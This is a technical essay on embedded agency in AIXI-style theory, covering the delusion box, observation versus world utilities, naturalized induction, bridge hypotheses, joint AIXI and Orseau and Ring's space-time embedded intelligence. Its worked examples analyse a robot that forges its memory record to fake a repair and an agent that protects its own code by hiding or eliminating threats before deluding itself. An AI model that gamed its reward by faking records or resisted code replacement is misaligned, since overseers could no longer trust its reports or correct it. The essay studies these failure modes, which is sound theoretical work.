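Hibbard and Mennen both avoid the box by making utility depend on the world. For a Cartesian agent, though, replacing the world utility with an observation utility, as in the paperclip example, doesn't change the expected utility of any policy. Let w(q) be the prior probability of world-program q, and let U(q, h) be the value of what happens in q if the agent's complete history is h. The expected utility of a policy π is

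EU(π) = Σ over q of w(q) · Σ over h of P(h | π, q) · U(q, h)

Collecting the terms that share a history gives

EU(π) = Σ over h of P(h | π) · u(h), where u(h) = Σ over q of w(q | h) · U(q, h)

Here w(q | h) is the probability of q after history h, so u(h) is the expected world utility given h. To count as a utility function, u must not depend on the policy π, and it doesn't. P(h | π, q) is the probability that π chooses the actions in h, times the probability that q produces the percepts in h in response. The first factor is the same for every q, so it cancels when we compute w(q | h). People discussing Mennen's proposal on LessWrong pointed out this equivalence in 2012.

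A greenhouse example with made-up numbers illustrates the delusion box. A robot in a cold greenhouse can either repair the heater or press a switch, and then sees a temperature reading of 20 or 5 degrees. Repairing the heater works with probability 0.8. Pressing the switch always produces a reading of 20, but the switch has only a 0.1 chance of being connected to a backup heater. The world utility is 1 if the greenhouse gets warm and 0 otherwise.

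| History | Probability if the robot repairs | Probability if it presses | Value of the reading alone | u(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, 20° | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair, 5° | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, 20° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A robot that values only the reading expects a utility of 0.8 from repairing the heater and 1 from pressing the switch, so it presses the switch. A robot with utility u expects 0.8 from repairing and 0.1 from pressing, so it repairs the heater. Both have utility functions over histories. The second robot behaves well because u takes into account the action in the history, and a reading of 20 is weak evidence of the temperature after the robot presses a switch that probably only changes the reading.

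The robot's choice here depends on whether u has actions among its inputs. If u depended only on the reading, with value x for 20 degrees and y for 5 degrees, repairing would be worth 0.8x + 0.2y and pressing the switch would be worth x. The robot would then repair the heater only if y were greater than x, that is, if it preferred cold readings. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this kind of utility function, since its goal depends only on percepts. In a longer history, earlier percepts might reveal the deception, for instance if the robot had read the wiring diagram and then seen its own arm reach for the switch.

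So Ring and Orseau are right about the agents they studied, but the fault lies in which function of the history those agents maximize, not in valuing histories. Orseau's suggestion about knowledge-seeking also looks too strong for Cartesian agents. An agent with utility u can't expect to gain by fooling itself, because the average of u over everything it might see after pressing the switch equals the expected world utility of pressing it. It can still make a mistake, since it would press the switch if it gave the backup heater a probability of 0.85, and if it was wrong it would never find out.

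Dewey shows even more quickly that some observation utilities are safe. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to the histories in which every action is the one the policy would choose, and 0 to all others. The policy is then optimal, so we can pick one that never touches the box. This only helps a designer who already knows what the agent should do in every situation.

Writing down a good u directly is hard. Mennen considered utility functions that punish actions that look like wireheading, and warned that the agent would exploit any flaw in the rule. Deriving u from a world utility U avoids having to list the actions to punish, but the result depends on the prior, so two agents with the same U and different priors need different observation utilities. Calculating u(h) also requires dividing by the total weight of all the programs that fit h. A program can approximate that total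 from below, but the resulting estimates of u(h) can move both up and down.

### When the agent can rewrite its history

For a Cartesian agent, the history is both what happened and what the agent remembers. An embedded agent keeps its history in a physical memory, so what it remembers can differ from what happened.

Ring and Orseau go part of the way towards this in a second model, where the environment can read and replace the agent's code. They consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The best reward maximizer then sets the delusion box to give a reward of 1 and keeps receiving it for as long as its code survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent with a box might first seek safety, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and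 then delude itself once it is safe. But an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code and supplies it with the true history, which includes even the replacement of the code as a percept. A utility function over histories can take that replacement into account, so the conversion from U to u still works in this model.

This stops working when the robot can also change its memory. (The argument from here on extends the greenhouse example and is not Ring and Orseau's.) Now the robot has a third option, which is to leave the heater broken and write "repair, 20°" into its memory, with no trace of the forgery. If its utility is u applied to whatever its memory contains at the end, forging is worth 1 and repairing is worth 0.8. The robot therefore forges the record, even though the same u kept it away from the switch.

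Correcting u for possible forgery makes it depend on the policy. The corrected value of the record "repair, 20°" is the probability that the greenhouse is warm given that the memory contains this record. The value is 1 if the robot always repairs, since the record is then always true, and 0 if it always forges. If it does each half the time, genuine records appear with probability 0.4 and forged ones with probability 0.5, so the value is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. In the Cartesian derivation the policy cancelled because the history showed which actions the agent had taken, and a forged record doesn't show this.

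If an agent can write any record it likes, no utility function over records makes honest work strictly better than the best forgery. Some record has the highest utility, or comes as close to the highest as one wishes, and the agent can get that utility for certain by forging it. Honest work leads to some mixture of records, whose average utility can't be higher. This applies to knowledge-seeking too, because the agent could fill its memory with wildly improbable data and erase the record of having made them up. The argument assumes complete control over the memory, so a utility function can still make use of any part of the record stored on hardware the agent can't alter.

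The environment can also alter an agent's record of its observations without the agent planning it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had studied environments that can read and write an agent's memory of its history, and that it seems difficult in general for the agent to notice such changes. They also found that in some of these environments no deterministic policy is optimal, although AIXI's deterministic policy is optimal in the Cartesian setting.

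A designer could respond by applying u to the history that actually happens, whatever the memory records. Before acting, the robot can foresee that forging the record would leave the greenhouse cold, and the history it evaluates would include the forging. Forging therefore has a utility of 0, and the robot repairs the heater. But the designer has to specify which physical events are the robot's actual actions and percepts, which is the same problem as with Emmy's camera. If the designer chooses the numbers in memory as the percepts, the robot can forge them again.

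## Naturalized induction: learning about a world that contains the learner

A designer who can't specify which physical events are the robot's percepts might let the robot learn this from experience. To do so, the robot needs hypotheses that include it as one physical object among others. Naturalized induction is the study of such hypotheses, which Solomonoff induction doesn't provide.

A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that prints percepts. To produce them, the program may simulate a whole planet, including a robot that looks exactly like the predictor. But Solomonoff induction tests only the program's output against the data, and nothing in the theory identifies the simulated robot as the predictor. If a rock crushes that robot in the simulation, the program can keep printing percepts as if the robot were intact.

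Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this as a Cartesian barrier that lets through only sensory bits and action bits. A computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, so the world could affect it without sending it a percept, and it would affect the world in ways it didn't choose. Bensinger lists three symptoms of the barrier: AIXI doesn't expect to die, it cares only about its own percepts, and it has no notion of improving the machine it runs on.

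### The anvil problem

The usual illustration is an anvil that hangs over the agent's computer. Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has perceived. One is 20 bits long and keeps printing percepts whatever happens to the computer. The other is 23 bits long because it has an extra clause that ends the output if something crushes the computer. The first program has 8 times the weight of the second, so the agent assigns probability 1/9 to the anvil ending its percepts. If the rest of its life is worth a reward of 1 and dropping the anvil earns a bonus of 0.2, dropping it is worth 0.2 + 8/9, or about 1.09, which is more than 1, so the agent drops it.

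Watching anvils crush a thousand other computers wouldn't change its mind. Both programs predict those scenes equally well, and they disagree only about what the agent will perceive when its own computer breaks. (The example depends on the extra clause costing bits. A program that simulates the computer and reads the percepts off its memory might not need one, and there is no general rule about which kind of program is shorter.) The agent can't learn from its own death either, since it can't update after dying, as Bensinger remarked in the comments under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*

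Bensinger (2014) wrote in *Bridge Collapse* that a physical agent might need to foresee such an accident and give it some probability. A commenter, V_V, replied that a Cartesian agent can do this too, if "destroys me" means putting the world in a state where the agent can never gain reward again. Bensinger accepted this but thought an agent needs to know much more about the physical conditions of its computations than when they will end.

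V_V was right that a Cartesian agent can represent the accident, but learning about it safely is harder. V_V regarded this as a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where some mistakes are irreversible but researchers usually assume that none are. He doubted that the problem has a general solution without supervision or a prior designed for the particular environment.

Another commenter, Adele_L, gave an example that involves more than irreversible mistakes. A Cartesian AI looking for more computing power notices a powerful computer within easy reach. It reprograms the computer and destroys itself, because the computer was its own. The AI might know that reprogramming a computer wipes whatever was running on it, but it doesn't believe that it is running on this one.

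### A predictor that rules out its own existence

V_V also thought that computable versions of AIXI could easily represent themselves as part of their environment. Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a Solomonoff inductor considers only programs shorter than l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, there are about a million such programs, and running them all can take a billion steps per turn. A world that contains the inductor has to carry out those steps too. But every hypothesis the inductor considers stops at 1,000 steps per turn, so the inductor gives probability zero to every world it could be in.

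Raising l and t doesn't help, because the inductor's own running time grows with them. The inductor would have to reason about worlds it can't compute, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts such as what a program will output. Soares thought no existing theory of logical uncertainty was satisfactory. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that AIXI has another problem besides being too big to run. AIXI works by assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses, which removes problems that embedded agents have to solve.

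Soares lists three things that a definition of naturalized induction would need:

- **A set of possible worlds.** Most programs don't contain the agent at all, and nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain one. The set also has to include the real world, whose physics may differ from anything now known.
- **A way to score the agent's predictions.** Solomonoff's score adds up how well the agent predicts each bit. It is unclear whether an embedded agent should score better for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings more predictable.
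- **A prior over those worlds.** It should favor simple worlds, but simplicity is harder to define for worlds than for programs that print bits.

### The Heating Up game

The barrier also restricts which decision problems an agent can face. In Soares's Heating Up game, a box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes a huge amount of computation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat coming from the agent, and the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If the agent overheats, it gets 0 whatever it does. Otherwise, it gets 1 for taking a single prize and 10 for cracking the box.

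Suppose two robots have the same policy, which is to crack the box. One searches for the solution, overheats and gets 0. The other has the solution in storage, stays cool and gets 10. The Legg-Hutter measure assigns both robots the same score because its environments depend only on the agent's actions, which are identical here, while the heat depends on how each robot computes its action.

A reader named benjyhirsch objected to this in a comment on So8res's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), the LessWrong post in which Soares announced the report. An agent with heat sensors could include their readings in its percepts and learn which actions lead to high readings. If it later took over new cameras and microphones, it would predict an abrupt change in the data. On this view, the agent learns facts about its embedding from its percepts, just as it learns any other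 facts.

Soares conceded that an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score might win the game if it had a heat channel. But AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, would almost certainly lose, because it can't consider computing less for a few steps. It runs the same enormous search on every turn, whichever action it chooses. Its sensors would show the same high temperature after every action, so it could learn that the prizes always burn, but not that computing less would save them.

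The objection holds for facts that vary with the agent's actions. A robot can learn from its percepts that climbing stairs heats its motors, but it can't learn this way about the effects of computations it never varies, or about events that end its percepts the first time they happen. In any case, Soares was more concerned with the definition of intelligence than with this one game. The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't test for the ability to win the game, even if a high-scoring agent happens to win.

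Benjyhirsch also argued that an agent's values may as well be a function of its history, since it has to base its decisions on its observations anyway. Soares agreed that the agent has only its observations and its prior to go on. But if the goal is to have more diamonds in the real world, the function has to turn percepts into a model of the world, find the diamonds in it and count them. "But that's not a value function, that's most of an AGI!" he wrote. This is the function u(h) that converts a world utility into an observation utility for a Cartesian agent, which exists but contains all the hard parts.

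A third suggestion, from a reader called Pentashagon, was to remove AIXI's action channel and let it act only through the side effects of its computation, such as heat. Soares pointed out that AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff inductor, which would update its beliefs every turn but not try to manage those side effects.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger illustrates bridge hypotheses with Cai, a reasoner that sees a series of colors and believes it is a tile in a small grid. The other tiles are black, white or gray and change according to fixed laws. Cai observes colors, but its theory describes the tiles only by these shades. To test the theory, Cai needs a rule such as "a black tile looks cyan". A bridge hypothesis is a rule like this that an agent holds with some probability and can revise.

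Two theories fit what Cai has seen. In the first, each shade always produces the same color, but the laws of the grid are complicated. In the second, a gray tile to the north looks like a black one, which allows much simpler laws. The lengths in this table are made up.

| Theory | Laws | Bridge | Total | Total if bridge bits count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular bridge, complicated laws | 12 bits | 3 bits | 15 bits | 18 bits |
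| Irregular bridge, simple laws | 6 bits | 7 bits | 13 bits | 20 bits |

By total length, the second theory is 4 times as probable as the first. If bridge bits count double, the first is 4 times as probable as the second. The theories predict different colors from now on, so the penalty for complicated bridges affects which colors the agent expects, and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* notes that a designer might get the penalty wrong. If bridge bits don't count at all, any world fits any data. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience.

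A Solomonoff inductor avoids this choice because each of its programs prints percepts directly and so has a bridge built in. Vanessa Kosoy explained the drawback to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics alone aren't a valid hypothesis for such an agent, because they don't specify what its camera will show. The agent has to add a complex translation from quantum fields to pixels.

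The translation also distorts the agent's idea of simplicity. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. "All pixels black" is easy to describe in terms of percepts, so the clause may add only 10 bits, making the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable than ordinary physics. A physicist would have to describe one particular camera in terms of particles. If that took 300 bits, the hypothesis would be less probable than ordinary physics by a factor of 2^300, too improbable to consider.

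Kosoy also said that a Cartesian agent can't reason about what happened before it existed, such as its own evolution. This seems too strong, since a program can simulate the distant past to compute percepts. But the agent can't express the idea that those events produced the agent itself.

An observation utility needs a bridge for the same reason a prediction does. Suppose Cai's utility is the number of cyan patches it sees, and the tile to its south is black, the one to its north is gray, and the other two are white. With the regular bridge, Cai sees one cyan patch. With the irregular bridge, it sees two, because the gray tile also looks cyan. The same grid state therefore has a utility of 1 under the regular bridge and 2 under the irregular one.

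A designer could write a fixed bridge into the agent, but this works only if the designer is right about the hardware and the hardware doesn't change. Bensinger worries that even a sensible framework for bridges might fail to predict what an agent will perceive after it expands its visual system onto new hardware.

Doing without bridges altogether is harder. A learning agent needs a process that delivers new data, a process that those data can change, and a link between the two. Without new data it has only fixed memories, without a process for the data to change it perceives colors forever but never expects anything, and without the link it collects data and throws them away. The only candidate Bensinger knew of for avoiding bridges was UDT, which has no hypotheses to update, and he said he didn't understand it well enough to judge. Kosoy replied that her formalism doesn't separate bridge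 hypotheses from the rest, because it starts from an innate model that already contains bridging rules.

### Joint AIXI

A more modest way to weaken the barrier is to have the agent predict its own actions, as Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI does. Each of its hypotheses is a program that outputs the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, including the actions. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI appends it to the history and uses the universal distribution to predict what comes next.

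This makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. Suppose that two equally likely hypotheses remain. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and a reward arrives with probability 0.8 whether or not it presses. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Pressing doesn't affect the reward, so AIXI would expect a reward with probability 0.5 after either action. For joint AIXI, pressing raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9. It expects a reward with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if it presses and 0.26 if it doesn't, so it presses. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world.

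The test environment for joint AIXI is probably one of the simplest possible. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. AIXI's mixture is certain to learn this. If the copying environment has a weight of 2^(−10), the mixture always gives the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 2^(−10). Each time the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 or less, the probability of the sequence is multiplied by 0.9 or less, so this can happen at most 65 times, whatever the agent does.

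Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts goes to 0. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a binary sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. The repeated bits are easy to predict, but the Solomonoff measure's probability for them doesn't converge to 1. No program can produce such a sequence, so the actions must come from an uncomputable adversary.

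Normalization solves the problem for deterministic environments. In any such environment, joint AIXI's normalized probability for the correct percept converges to 1. This holds for every sequence of actions, even an adversarial one, as long as the history never ends.

Together, the two theorems show that the lost probability goes to programs that print the action and then produce no more output. It doesn't go to the wrong digit, since rescaling is enough to fix joint AIXI's predictions. If we interpret the end of output as death, joint AIXI can assign a substantial probability to dying before the next reward at infinitely many steps, even in a completely harmless environment.

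Wyeth and Hutter assume adversarial actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they can't treat its actions as samples from its own beliefs. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the bad sequence, so we don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They think the positive theorem is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but this is also an open question. The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning, which they would want to match the results for AIXI.

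One variant first converts each joint hypothesis into an environment and then mixes the environments. The weights then depend on how well each hypothesis has predicted the percepts, not the actions. This mixture gives every history at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor, so the copying environment can't make it fail.

### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Reflective oracles remove the reason for assuming an adversary, because they allow the agent to be one of its own hypotheses. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with a probability above p?", and M may consult the oracle itself. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies.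 If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and M would output 0, and if it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and M would output 1. Both cases are contradictory, but at exactly 1/2 the oracle can answer yes half the time, so M outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent.

Wyeth and Hutter note that a program can approximate one such oracle in the limit, so AIXI with this oracle has a randomized algorithm that keeps improving its answer the longer it runs. That is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But the model assumes unlimited computation, so they find it unclear how it applies to recursive self-improvement. It also wouldn't help with the Heating Up game, because nothing in the model makes thinking produce heat.

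Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. This works only if the policies it considers include an optimal one, which reflective oracles can ensure.

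Wyeth and Hutter describe Self-AIXI as less general than joint AIXI because it treats its policy and its environment as independent. In the button example, an agent with independent beliefs would learn nothing about the reward from its own button presses, so it would expect a reward with probability 0.5 either way. Assuming independence avoids the odd behavior but rules out worlds in which the same cause shaped both the agent and its surroundings.

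### Predicting a universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, drops the assumption of independence and uses reflective oracles to handle the consequences. Its agents have beliefs about universes, each of which describes both the agent's policy and its environment. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions about itself and about other agents that are predicting it.

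In this theory, an agent should expect other agents to resemble it before it has seen them. Suppose it takes a 1,000-bit program to describe one agent. Two unrelated agents then take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000, so a Solomonoff prior strongly favors the universe with the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always creates some dependence between an agent's policy and its environment.

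Whether an agent expects its copy to choose as it does can change its action. Suppose that two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that considers the other's choice independent of its own defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

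*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the environment instead. The environment is a universal computer that simulates the agent through its own state transitions, so the agent is part of the world's computation. The environment also serves as the reference machine for measuring complexity, which avoids an arbitrary choice of machine. But the paper still describes what an agent can do by its input-output behavior, written as a string. Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues likewise start from a sequence whose entries are already labelled as actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring had gone further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

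### From beliefs to utilities

Suppose that someone solved naturalized induction and could give the robot a reasonable probability P(w, b) for every combination of a world w and a bridge b. The expected utility of a policy π would then be

EU(π) = Σ over w and b of P(w, b) · u(b(w, π))

where b(w, π) is the history that bridge b reads off world w when the robot follows π. The formula has the robot work out where its percepts are, so the designer no longer has to. But evidence can only decide between bridges that have made different predictions, and some of the differences that matter for utility haven't shown up yet.

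The robot from the earlier example can either repair its heater, with a 0.8 chance of success, or leave it broken and write "20°" into its memory. Its utility is 1 if it perceives 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. One bridge identifies its percept with the thermometer's signal, and the other with the number in memory. The signal and the number have always agreed, so the robot's experience fits both bridges equally well and their relative probability depends only on their lengths. Repairing the heater has an expected utility of 0.8 under either bridge. Writing the number has a utility of 0 under the signal bridge and 1 under the memory bridge, so its expected utility is the probability of the memory bridge.

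If the signal bridge takes 5 bits and the memory bridge 4, that probability is 2/3 and the robot repairs the heater. If the memory bridge takes only 2 bits, the probability is 8/9 and the robot forges the reading. Forging the reading wouldn't be a fair test of the memory bridge, because the robot would then find "20°" in its memory, take this as its percept and conclude that the memory bridge was right.

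The formula also assumes that a bridge maps each world to exactly one history. If somebody has copied the robot, a theory of induction that predicts each copy's percepts doesn't determine how much each copy's history should count towards utility. In a world where nobody built the robot, there is no history. An agent that updates on its percepts can discard such a world, because the percepts show that the agent exists, but an updateless agent never discards worlds, so it needs a utility for that one too.

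## Measuring the intelligence of an agent that its environment computes

An agent needs a bridge between the world and its percepts only if its utility depends on percepts. Utility could instead depend on the physical state of the part of the world where the agent is. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) takes this approach. It develops a measure of intelligence, like the Legg-Hutter measure, for agents that the environment computes and can destroy. It builds the measure in stages, each of which moves more of the agent into the environment.

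### Limited time and memory

The Legg-Hutter measure ignores how long an agent takes to act. AIXI gets the highest score, but Orseau and Ring point out that an actual AIXI would compute forever and never act. They therefore combine the measure with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which compares only programs that a given computer can run. The program runs for a fixed time at each step, such as 0.01 seconds. If it has no action ready by then, the computer sends a default action.

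In the combined version, a program gets t̃ computing steps per interaction and l̃ bits of memory for its code and data. It reads the latest percept and outputs an action and the program that will run at the next step. The new program may be the old one with the percept written into it, which is how the agent remembers things. Utility is still a function of the history of actions and percepts.

Self-modification is useful here because resources are limited. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves that a Cartesian agent with unlimited resources never changes its policy if it would do so only for a strict improvement. But an agent with 1,000 computing steps per turn might gain a lot by replacing a slow routine with a faster one.

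### Code and memory inside the environment

The next version is the space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are part of the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. This could be the one it proposed or an update that a programmer installed. An infinitely fast device outside the world still runs the program.

Actions and percepts are no longer separate. The greenhouse robot can act by writing "repair the heater" into its own memory, where the environment reads it, and the environment can deliver a percept by writing "20°" into the same memory. So the program the agent proposes already contains the action, and the program the environment returns contains the percept. Orseau and Ring add that such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI can't do.

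They also claim that no reinforcement learner is now asymptotically as good as every other in all environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that gives π a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1 forever. It can do this because it can read the agent's code. (It has to remember the initial code, since otherwise π could change one line of itself and start collecting rewards.)

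As worded, the claim also holds for Cartesian agents that can make irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Whichever door it opens, there is some environment in which an agent that opened the other door does better. But a Cartesian agent fails because of its actions, whereas in Orseau and Ring's environment, two programs that always send the same actions can get different rewards because one contains an extra comment.

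The claim is compatible with a measure that ranks agents by their average performance. An environment has to contain a description of π to single it out. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the environment's weight under a universal prior is about 2^(−1000), so the environment hardly affects the average.

### The final value equation

In the last version, the space-time-embedded agent, the environment also runs the agent's program. The agent's computation and the environment's response become a single transition from one state of the agent to the next. The value of a sequence of states is

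V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ over π_t of ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

and the best agent is

π* = argmax over π₁ of length at most l̃, V(π₁)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π_t is the complete state of the agent at step t, including its code and its memory.
- ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) is the probability that the environment produces the state π_t after the earlier states.
- u(π₁…π_t) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the sequence of states so far.
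- γ_t is the discount for step t, and all the discounts add up to 1.
- V(π₁…π_t), inside the brackets, is the expected value of everything after step t.
- l̃ is the maximum length of the initial program in bits.

V(π₁) is the expected sum of γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) from step 2 onwards. The AIXI formula has a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses an action at each one. Here the only maximum is over π₁, and the environment computes everything that follows. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the people who write the initial program make a genuine choice, though these people are also part of the environment.

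The measure no longer includes the time limit t̃, because the environment determines how much the agent computes. It still needs the length limit l̃, because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long, such as a table with an entry for every possible situation. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial program, π₁, so the agent can grow later.

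An embedded agent changes the world by calculating the consequences of its actions, which raises a problem of self-reference. The equation needs no theory of self-reference because it scores each initial program by what happens when the environment runs it. The highest-scoring program handles self-reference as well as it needs to, but the equation doesn't help anyone write that program. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider the framework more realistic than the traditional one. They also show, in a model based on formal logic, that naive ways of reasoning about future versions of oneself can lead to the procrastination paradox.

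### The agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring's example is an agent in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all follow one rule. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. The initial program is a pattern in a small square of cells, and anything may surround the square. One part of the pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 otherwise.

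Suppose the heart is a block of 2 × 2 live cells, which never changes if left alone. A glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, can destroy it. Another pattern, the eater, absorbs gliders that arrive along a particular path. The square has room for the heart and one eater, and γ_t is 0.01 for steps 2 to 101. The probabilities and times in this table are made up.

| Surroundings | Probability | Heart alone | Eater to the northwest | Eater to the southeast |
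|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glider | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glider from the northwest, due at step 10 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Glider from the southeast, due at step 40 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| **V(π₁)** | | **0.600** | **0.876** | **0.724** |

The best initial program puts the eater to the northwest. A larger l̃ would leave room for both eaters and allow a value of 1. In more complicated surroundings, the best program might have to learn about its environment and move out of the way.

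Nothing in the winning pattern represents its utility function. The pattern contains no number that stands for survival and does not calculate expected value. The utility function is part of the definition of V, and a designer uses it to compare patterns from outside.

The utility function also doesn't have to track the agent's body. The boundary between the pattern and its surroundings may blur or disappear once they interact. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later states π_t as a "window" onto the part of the environment that the utility function takes as input. This window can cover the entire grid, while π₁ remains small.

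The choice of window affects the agent's utility. Suppose the heart is a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps and starts in the corner of a 10 × 10 window. After about 28 steps it begins to leave the window and its utility drops to 0, although the glider is intact. With a window that covers the whole grid, its utility stays at 1.

A window on the whole grid gives a world utility. A window on the memory cells that hold the agent's readings gives something like an observation utility, but somebody still has to choose the cells and decide how to read them. This second window also brings back the forgery problem. If utility is 1 whenever a certain cell of the greenhouse robot's memory contains "20°", the best initial program starts with "20°" in that cell and protects it, just as the other agent protects its heart.

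The framework solves the problem of missing histories. A window always has some contents, even after an anvil has crushed the agent, so utility is always defined. Copies of the agent outside the window don't make utility ambiguous, because they don't affect it. But a designer who wants those copies to count has to enlarge the window and write a utility function that recognizes them.

### Where the probabilities come from

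The ranking in the table depends on where gliders are likely to come from. If a glider from the northwest has probability 0.1 and one from the southeast 0.4, the northwest eater is worth 0.752 and the southeast eater 0.908. These probabilities come from ρ, which the framework doesn't specify. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ is the universe we live in.

Most critics of the framework raise this point. Vanessa Kosoy finds it too general unless something constrains ρ. Hibbard admires its ability to express any way of embedding an agent, but objects that it offers no way to calculate ρ, which he attributes to the lack of any assumption about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter's doubts, mentioned earlier, are similar. Soares adds that the framework explains little about naturalized induction, because ρ has to contain our beliefs about the environment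 from the start.

These objections are fair, but they don't show that the equation is wrong. Every expected utility needs a probability distribution, and given a distribution, the equation correctly defines what makes an initial program good. Orseau and Ring suggest, at least for the earlier versions, a universal distribution biased with all the knowledge that seems relevant.

The bias matters most because, without it, a universal prior over sequences of window contents gives a lot of weight to trivial worlds, such as one that repeats π₁ forever. Every heart survives in that world, so the world adds the same amount to every design's score. The choice between the eaters then depends on whether the reference machine needs, say, 12 bits for gliders from the northwest and 13 for gliders from the southeast, or the reverse.

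A designer can do better by using what people have observed about the real world. But those observations are the designer's percepts, so the method still relies on a labelled history. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* raises the related objection that the framework defines intelligence through a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent can't step outside the universe to do this.

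### A universal prior over mind-states

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger 2017, first drafted in 2014) replaces ρ with a universal prior and takes the evidence from the agent itself. The sequence now consists of mind-states, which are snapshots of a brain detailed enough to determine how it will behave. Leuenberger uses the whole brain because sensory nerve signals don't fully determine experience. For example, damage to the visual cortex changes what a person sees even if the eyes send the same signals.

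The agent knows only that its present mind-state, a, occurs somewhere in the sequence, so the position gets a universal prior too. Leuenberger expects that the shortest program for a human mind-state computes the history of the universe, then finds and extracts the brain. The extracting part serves as a bridge hypothesis, and the longer it is, the lower its prior probability.

Leuenberger makes utility depend on one mind-state at a time and derives

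V(a) = Σ over b of w(b | a) · u(b)

where the weight w(b | a) equals 2^(−K(b | a)) up to a constant factor, and K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that computes b from a. Ignoring the constant, a mind-state that takes 10 bits to compute from a gets 8 times the weight of one that takes 13 bits. The state b may belong to a copy of the agent or to another person. The formula therefore has an answer to how much copies count, and Leuenberger uses it to ask whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational.

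This gives a definite prior but still no definite utility function. Leuenberger describes u as the pleasure minus the suffering in a brain at one moment and assumes that it is simple, but he gives no rule for determining it from a mind-state. The weights are also incomputable, and he calls finding efficient approximations "the grand challenge". He gives no numerical answers to the philosophical questions he discusses.

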